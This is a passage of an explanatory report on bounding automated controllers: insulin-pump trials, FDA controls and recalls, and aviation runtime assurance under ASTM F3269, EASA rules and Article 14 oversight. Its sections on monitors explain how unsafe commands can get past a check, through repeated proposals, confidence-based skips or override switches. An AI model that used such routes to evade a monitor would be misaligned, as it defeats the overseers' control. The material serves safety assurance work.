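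These simulated meal tests show what happens after a wrong meal announcement, but not how often people make one, whether they will wake up for an alarm, or whether they will report food they aren't eating to get more insulin. Engineers would need to study users to find out.

*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator also left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. A 2017 version added these changes and the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn.

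An algorithm can also perform well in a test because its designers tuned it on the same equations the test uses. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) says that the model used for design will generally differ from the one used for testing, and that the testing model may need to cover more of the body's responses.

### What the trials found

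Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Three trials tested systems that people can now use at home:

| | Control-IQ, 2019 | iLet, 2022 | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 168, aged 14 or older | 326, aged 6 or older | 240, aged 6 to 70 |
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Comparison | Randomised: a pump and sensor without closed-loop control | Randomised: usual care | The same people during 2 weeks of usual care |
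| Time in range | Rose from 61% to 71%, and stayed at 59% in the control group | 11 percentage points higher than with usual care | Rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in older participants |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | None in either group | 17.7 events per 100 person-years, against 10.8 with usual care | 3 events |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 case, with Control-IQ | Too few cases to compare the groups | 1 case |

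The Control-IQ result is strong evidence of a benefit. The gain of ten percentage points equals 2.4 hours a day, and all 168 participants completed the trial, as *New closed-loop insulin systems* notes. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* later combined seven randomised trials and found an improvement of 11.75 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97).

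The trials provide less evidence about rare emergencies. In the 2019 trial, 112 people used Control-IQ for six months, a total of 56 person-years, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. With 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only rates above about 5 events per 100 person-years.

In the iLet trial, researchers assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to usual care. Almost a third of the usual-care group already used some automated delivery. The higher rate of severe hypoglycaemia with the iLet could be due to chance. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, which combined several trials, calls the incidence "similar" in the two groups. But its confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 5.94, so the data are compatible with slightly lower odds or almost six times the odds. For ketoacidosis, the interval runs from 0.11 to 51.33, which is too wide to show whether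 the iLet changes the risk.

The same analysis found that the odds of having any adverse event were about 15 times as high with the iLet. The most common event in the 2022 trial was high glucose after a problem with the pump equipment, which cannot happen to people who inject insulin with a pen or syringe. When 90 people from the usual-care group later switched to the iLet for 13 weeks, one child developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set failed, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*. (The infusion set is the tube and the small part that goes under the skin.)

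The Omnipod 5 trial had no separate control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention participants received. Its investigators attributed none of the three episodes of severe low glucose to the automation. The ketoacidosis case followed a suspected infusion-site failure, and a dosing algorithm can't correct high glucose if insulin isn't reaching the body.

### Who stays in automatic mode

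Automation only helps while it is on. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analysed data from more than 9,000 users and found that the median user spent 94 per cent of the time in closed loop, which leaves about 1.4 hours a day outside it.

This figure probably overstates how well people in general keep using automatic mode. The analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use and enough sensor data, so the median excludes anyone who gave up after three months. To measure abandonment, researchers would have to follow everyone who started.

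People can also leave automatic mode without choosing to. A Control-IQ pump turns automation back on when sensor readings return, whereas the MiniMed 780G needs a fingerstick reading after switching to manual mode. Someone who is asleep or busy may therefore stay in manual mode longer with the 780G.

### Fewer announcements and learned controllers

A system that needed no meal announcements would remove one source of human error, but glucose from an unannounced meal can rise well before the insulin given in response takes effect. Cambridge University Hospitals tells Control-IQ users that they still need to count carbohydrates and give timely boluses, because the system responds less well to rapid changes.

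Researchers have tested fully automated delivery in people with type 2 diabetes. One randomised trial, *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, involved adults on dialysis. The 26 people in its main analysis had glucose levels between about 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8 per cent of the time with the automated system and 37.7 per cent on standard treatment. In another trial, *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but only 26 people used the system. These results are encouraging for type 2 diabetes, but many people with type 2 still make some insulin, so the results don't establish that people with type 1 can stop announcing meals.

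Other researchers are replacing the dosing rules with trained networks. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with a controller that uses a model to plan ahead. The researchers tested it on 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual children in a version of the UVA/Padova simulator. A limiter can bound a learned controller as Simplex does, but because the delay still applies, the limiter has to reject an excessive dose before it is delivered, using an estimate of active insulin that may be wrong.

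### What the FDA asks for

In July 2019 Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ as a new type of device. The agency agreed in December, basing its decision on the 168-person trial, as Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews. Companies can now bring a similar algorithm to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as long as it meets binding requirements called special controls.

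The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out these controls. Manufacturers must provide:

- clinical data from the people who will use the device, in realistic conditions
- a human factors study showing that intended users can operate it safely
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails and when it returns
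- a record of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections
- a plan that assigns responsibility for complaints, investigations and injury reports among the makers of the connected devices

The last requirement matters because low blood glucose caused by one company's sensor may look like a fault in another company's algorithm. The FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after sale to look for rare harms that the trials were too small to measure.

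The non-binding 2023 guidance covers all devices that adjust treatment using measurements of the body, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It recommends limits on the total amount delivered, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to. For insulin, this is the active-insulin limit.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider the user's reaction time when a fallback needs a human response. If the instructions tell users to recognise an emergency and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. Boeing's assessment of MCAS lacked such evidence.

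The guidance lists complacency and loss of skill among the hazards, for the same reasons they are hazards for drivers who supervise automated steering. An iLet user who has not calculated a dose for years may find it hard to go back to injections when the device stops after 72 hours. Automation can also hide a problem. If an infection makes someone less sensitive to insulin, the algorithm may keep glucose steady by giving more, so the person misses an early sign of illness. The FDA therefore recommends showing users how much treatment the device is delivering.

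Updates pose a separate problem, because the clinical evidence comes from an earlier version of the software. The FDA cleared submissions for Control-IQ+, the successor to Control-IQ, in May 2025 and April 2026, each after about ten weeks. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

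Automated insulin delivery systems need to be tested for how they handle gaps in sensor readings. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a fault that appeared when readings stopped and then returned. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, Control-IQ+ could calculate the wrong trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change. As an immediate remedy, Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ and continue with their preset rates, which are also the system's fallback.

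### A false alarm that stops the insulin

A larger recall in November 2026 concerned a safeguard in the pump itself. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), certain Tandem Mobi pumps can detect an occlusion, or blockage, when insulin is flowing normally. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault.

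Stopping the pump is reasonable when the blockage is real, because insulin that builds up behind it could arrive all at once when it clears. After a false alarm, stopping cuts off treatment that was working. The pump acts as a latched monitor that only a person can release, and that person may be asleep. If someone needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, sleeping through the alarm for 4 hours would eventually raise their glucose by about 200 mg/dL.

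A failure rate cannot be calculated from the injury count without the number of affected pumps. The count is still far higher than the four serious injuries that MedTech Dive reported for an earlier Mobi fault, in which the pump wrongly detected a motor problem and also stopped delivering insulin.

Tandem is removing the affected pumps and has sent updated instructions to other Mobi users. Instructions can help someone who is awake respond sooner, but repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore the alarms, as fighter pilots did with early ground warnings. An insulin user who ignores alarms could miss a real blockage.

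## Aviation rules for bounding functions that cannot be fully verified

Regulators could judge automated insulin delivery partly by watching people use it for months. A similar trial would provide little evidence about an aircraft function that must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours, so aviation authorities rely heavily on how engineers specified, built and checked the function. Neural networks fit this approach badly. Engineers train a network on data instead of writing its rules, so they cannot trace each part of it back to a requirement. Test coverage, a standard measure of how thoroughly tests exercise software, also loses its meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

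Runtime assurance offers a way around this. Engineers can leave the network unverified and verify the parts that limit what it can do.

### The parts in ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International describes this approach in F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its committee wrote the standard for drones, but the scope allows for aircraft with people on board. The design has five parts:

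| ASTM's name | What it does |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally issues the commands, and has not gone through accepted design assurance |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and the backup use them |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects which function is in control |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one function |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state, as the backup controller |

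Every part except the complex function has to be assured, meaning that its developers have enough evidence of rigorous work.

The input manager makes two kinds of check. One rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. The other compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves. A heading stuck at 90 degrees would pass the first check, but it should fail the second if a gyroscope shows that the aircraft is turning.

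The monitor uses two boundaries. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the monitor switches to a recovery function. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the runtime assurance has failed. Designers have to measure every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and make the gap between the boundaries wide enough to cover them all. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

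ASTM allows a person to be either the complex function or a recovery function. The standard's appendix on ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unassured function, because a licence does not cover all the ways people fail. This fits Auto GCAS well. Using a person as a recovery function is harder to justify, because a recovery function must be assured and the standard's numbered requirements include no way to assure a person.

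### A monitor and a recovery at every operating point

A monitor is no use where it cannot detect a problem or where no backup works. Designers therefore have to calculate the conditions that the monitors and the recovery functions both cover:

coverage = (all points where some recovery function works) ∩ (all points where some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that a point has to be in both sets. The aircraft may use the complex function only at those points.

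*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes one of the standard's examples, a learned autopilot that improves its flying while in service. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed the example. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly.

Suppose its designers want to use it from 80 to 200 knots. With invented limits for the monitor and the recovery function, the test gives:

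| Airspeed | Does the monitor work? | Does the recovery work? | May the learned autopilot fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 knots | Yes | No | No |
| 90 to 180 knots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 180 to 200 knots | No | Yes | No |

The designers can close the gaps with another monitor and another recovery function, or prohibit use of the learned autopilot at those speeds. They also need a margin inside the permitted range. An aircraft that can gain 2 knots per second could gain 6 knots if the monitor takes 1 second to react and the recovery function takes another 2 seconds to stop the acceleration, so the switch has to start by 174 knots to keep the aircraft from exceeding 180.

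The formula can overstate coverage. Suppose at some low altitude the only working monitor detects steep banks and triggers a recovery that levels the wings, but only a climb would save the aircraft. The formula counts this point as covered because a working monitor and a working recovery both exist there. Nagarajan and colleagues word the test more strictly, requiring a monitor that triggers a suitable recovery.

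Designers also have to choose which dimensions to include besides speed, such as altitude, load or icing, and a table cannot show a gap in a dimension they left out.

### The level of the function they bound

Civil aviation grades design assurance from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the parts that bound a complex function must meet the level that function would have needed. If the learned autopilot could cause a catastrophic crash, its input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A.

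The bounding parts need high assurance because nobody has shown how often the unassured function misbehaves. In the worst case it misbehaves on every flight, and the bounding parts alone have to prevent every crash. A cheaper, level D monitor would make the safety of the whole aircraft depend on level D evidence.

Runtime assurance therefore moves the most demanding work to other parts of the system instead of removing it. This still saves a lot of work if those parts are much simpler than the network. Engineers can even use a car industry component without ever having seen its source code.

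### What the FAA has accepted so far

The FAA considers learned functions case by case. It uses documents called issue papers to agree with a manufacturer on how to show that a new kind of technology meets existing rules. An example in a standard is not an approval, even when an FAA specialist wrote it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA chose this function for a trial because little could go wrong. The network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and the function needs level D assurance. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules. The agency did not lower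 the required assurance even though the network was only a small part of a larger system.

The FAA's first approvals are for networks that stop learning before they enter service. The learned autopilot in the ASTM example keeps learning in flight, so this policy doesn't cover it, however good its monitor is. It would also control the aircraft directly, whereas the Collins network's output is only advisory. The Collins approval is good evidence that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, but weak evidence that the FAA would accept one at level A behind a monitor.

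### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

If a system runs for T hours without failing, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to fly that many hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

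After a software update, engineers could not simply count hours logged on the old version as evidence for the new one. Simulation can produce hours faster, but engineers would then have to show that the simulator reproduces whatever would cause the one failure in a billion.

EASA requires evidence that a model behaves stably across all its intended operating conditions, including rare combinations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that, for a neural network, even a large number of tests leaves most possible inputs untried. Statistical tests can therefore support a claim of stable behavior, but no finite set of them can establish it for every input.

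### Pairing an ordinary channel with one that may be perfect

Engineers have long tried to reach very low failure rates by combining two systems, or channels, either of which can make the aircraft safe. If each failed once in 10,000 demands and the failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million. But two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, even when separate teams write them. Knight and Leveson found this in the 1980s, when they ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests and rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently.

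In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply two probabilities without that assumption. Channel A is an ordinary, complicated system with a measurable failure probability. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in service.

If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the safest assumption is that it fails every time A does. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect:

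probability of failure ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on a demand with probability 10⁻⁴ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻³, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁷. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B either has a fault or does not, and this does not affect whether A fails on the next demand. Testers can support the figure for A with about 30,000 failure-free demands, but they would need about 30 million to support 10⁻⁷ by testing the whole system.

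The figure for B is harder to support. It expresses how confident an assessor is that B has no faults, based on proofs, reviews and B's simplicity. An assessor might argue that at most one in 1,000 components developed this way would ever fail, but no large collection of such components exists to check this against.

The assessor is also uncertain about both figures, and the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose there is an even chance that the developers were careless. If they were careless, the probabilities are 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 1.9 × 10⁻³ for B. If they were careful, the probabilities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The averages are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the average of the products is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, almost twice the original bound. Littlewood and Rushby account for such links by adding a third number, the probability that some shared mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both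 channels.

In runtime assurance, A is the primary controller and B is the monitor with its backup. The argument then needs a failure rate for the primary controller, which the Simplex argument does not need. If that controller is a pilot or a frequently retrained network, the evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ may not apply to the next pilot or the next version. Without evidence about A, the assessor has to assume it always fails, and the bound rises to 10⁻³.

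Littlewood and Rushby also extend their analysis to false activations, which a reliable primary controller does not protect against. If a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect one would cause a dangerous false activation once in 10,000 hours, false activations alone contribute a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### How a shared sensor breaks the argument

Even a perfect program can give the wrong command if its data are wrong. Suppose both channels use the same altitude sensor, and on one demand in 100,000 the sensor gives a false reading that makes both fail. The pair then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the bound, even if B's software is perfect, and halving the number of faults in A would barely change that.

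The assessor could count the sensor as part of B, but a physical device that wears out or freezes over cannot plausibly be perfect. Separate sensors help, and ASTM's input manager can detect some false readings if it has an independent measurement to compare them with.

### Proving that the monitor works

The two-channel argument depends on strong evidence that the monitor is free of faults, and mathematical proof is the strongest kind available. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, 2024) presents a general model of the Simplex design, written in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model combines the software's decisions with equations for the machine's continuous motion. Its general safety result holds whatever the untrusted controller does, provided engineers prove that their own machine, monitor and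 backup meet the framework's conditions. The paper demonstrates this with automatic braking for a vehicle.

The wall example shows how a proof can catch a mistake that looks harmless. At distance 8 and speed 3.9, the monitor that simulated its backup rejected full acceleration because a tenth of a second later the vehicle could no longer have stopped in time. A monitor that used the correct formula for the safe set but applied it only to the present state would have allowed the command. Engineers who tried to prove the second monitor safe would fail at this step, whereas a tester might never try that speed and distance together.

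As with Guardrails, a proof does not rule out an inaccurate model or mistakes in the code. Copilot, another NASA tool, reduces the risk of coding mistakes by generating the monitor's code from a specification. The generated code uses a fixed amount of memory and runs in predictable time.

Solvers can sometimes prove facts about a neural network itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how a solver called Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers every input within its stated range, but only for properties that someone has written down.

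### Checking the backup during flight

Simplex requires a verified backup, which rules out some of the best candidates, such as optimising planners and neural networks. These might find an escape that a simple autopilot would miss, but their developers cannot prove that they will always find one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022) replaced this proof with checks during operation.

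At each step, the backup generates a complete plan for what to do after the primary controller's next command. As in the robot monitor of Thumm and colleagues, the machine carries out the command only if both it and the plan pass a safety check. Otherwise, the machine follows the last stored plan that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s, the architecture prevented collisions even though the neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

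A poor backup now reduces performance rather than safety, because its bad plans fail the check and the monitor intervenes more often. Safety now depends on the check, which needs an accurate model, correct sensor data and enough time to finish. The machine also has to start with one safe plan. An applicant using F3269 would have to explain what counts as the assured recovery function, since the backup is unverified. The most plausible answer is the stored plan together with the software that checked it.

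### When it does not matter who issues the command

These designs aim for a guarantee that holds whether the command comes from a pilot, a network or an attacker. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a guarantee holds and that a common way of checking commands does not achieve it.

Suppose a monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly accepts a dangerous command 5 per cent of the time. A planner that proposes a new command after each rejection gets another chance every time. If the test's errors are independent, at least one of 10 dangerous commands gets through with a probability of 40 per cent:

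1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 attempts, the probability is 92 per cent. This can happen even if the planner is not malicious, and a pilot who keeps trying variations of a rejected manoeuvre could have the same effect.

Wan and colleagues show that the monitor should instead compute a set of permitted commands, and that engineers should limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to limit the probability that an unsafe command passes the check, for any pilot or planner and any way of choosing from the set. A guarantee for the whole system also needs a certified backup and a rule that no command can reach the controls by another route.

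The last rule is stricter than it sounds because there is more than one way to bypass a monitor. If the monitor skips its check whenever a network reports high confidence, a network that is wrong but reports high confidence goes unchecked. A pilot's override switch, like the one on Auto GCAS, also bypasses the monitor.

The monitor also needs to know enough about the world. Suppose fog makes it unclear whether a wall is 6 or 10 units away, and a driver wants to travel at a speed from which the vehicle needs 8 units to stop. The monitor should allow this speed in one case and refuse it in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that for any such pair of cases

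α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest probability that the monitor allows the command in the dangerous case, β is the highest probability that it refuses the command in the safe case, and δ measures how well the available data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0 and the designers limit needless refusals to 5 per cent of safe cases, α must be at least 95 per cent. If a better sensor raises δ to 0.6, α must still be at least 35 per cent.

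Better software cannot remove this limit, but designers can avoid the choice by permitting only commands that are safe in both cases, which here means a speed suited to a wall 6 units away. They can also rule out one of the cases in advance, for example by keeping vehicles out of the area in fog.

The limit applies equally to a person who has only the monitor's data. A pilot who approves the decision from a display fed by the same sensor adds no information about where the wall is, although one who can also look out of the window may add some.

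### EASA's proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with general rules, while the FAA has started with individual projects. EASA published a proposal called NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no direct link to a decision |
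| 1 | Helps a person to get information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. It excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The learned autopilot from the ASTM standard could therefore fall outside the proposal for both reasons.

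The requirements fall into four areas, the first of which is assurance of the AI itself. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and show that the model handles new inputs. 120magl reports that the proposal sorts hazards into five classes, from deaths to no effect, and sets an assurance level according to the risk.

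The second area is human factors. Users need explanations that help them understand the system's output and its limits, and a workable way to override it. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists the loss of users' skills among the risks that EASA asks developers to assess.

The third area, risk mitigation, deals with the remaining risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA expects additional safety measures when nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its output. Runtime monitors are among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. This could give F3269 a place in European approvals, but only within the proposal's limits. EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B, and being part of a larger system does not reduce the assurance a component needs. ASTM's approach, by contrast, relies on the idea that strong bounding parts can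 make up for an unassured component.

EASA's caution is easier to defend for level A than for lower levels. At level A, an overlooked gap in coverage or a shared sensor could cause a catastrophe, and operators have little experience with learned components. If a monitor has a small, well-tested task and its own sensors, refusing it any credit could keep out a network that would make flying safer.

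The fourth area is in-service monitoring. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. Engineers may retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

### Where the proposal stands

The consultation closed on 10 February 2026, according to 120magl. In September 2026, EASA still described the document as a proposal. It contains only general requirements, and a second proposal has to connect them to the rules for aircraft, operations, air traffic control and other fields. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules to amend.

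On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a draft concept paper that goes further than the proposal. It extends EASA's guidance to level 3, where the person may be elsewhere or absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Comments were due by 12 August. A concept paper gives manufacturers early guidance on what EASA may ask for, so it does not make level 3 systems approvable.

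ED-324, the technical standard that both regulators hope to use, is also late. European and American standards bodies are writing it together. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as its publication date, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. The FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses mainly on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs.

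### What Article 14 requires

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 concerns human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
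- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item suits a factory machine better than an aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. For a learned autopilot, the equivalent would be a button that hands control to an assured recovery function.

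Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act excludes aviation products from most of its provisions because they already have their own safety law. Article 108 amends that law, so the EU must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore be subject to Article 14's requirements in whatever form EASA's final rules adopt them.

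Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The compliance date for aircraft depends instead on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

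The main objection to such duties is that they assume people can intervene effectively. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argued that the policies can also do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails.

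Evidence from cockpits and cars supports the first part of this argument. Pilots can need 8 seconds or more to act on an urgent alert, and drivers who supervise reliable automation stop watching closely. If a learned autopilot can leave its safe set within 3 seconds, an override button will rarely prevent an accident, even though it satisfies the wording about overriding the system.

Article 14 partly answers this objection. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a manufacturer whose users have no time to react has arguably failed to comply. It also explicitly mentions overreliance. But it does not specify a response time or success rate, or require testing with real users. A manufacturer could point to a manual, a warning light and a stop button, and an assessor would have no numerical threshold for rejecting them.

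EASA's September paper accepts that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations. By contrast, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight at all times. Pilots' ability to recognise situations that a system's designers never considered is a strong argument for keeping them in charge of the flight, but it does much less to justify relying on them to catch a fault within seconds.

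The two tasks can be separated, with an assured monitor handling whatever happens too fast for a person and the pilot deciding where to go, whether to use the learned function at all, and what to do after the monitor has intervened. Where a safety case still counts on the pilot as a backup, regulators could ask for the same kind of evidence as for any other recovery function. Manufacturers could introduce unannounced faults during long, uneventful simulator sessions with ordinary airline pilots and count how many respond correctly in time. If only half did, the pilot backup would only halve the risk left by the monitor.
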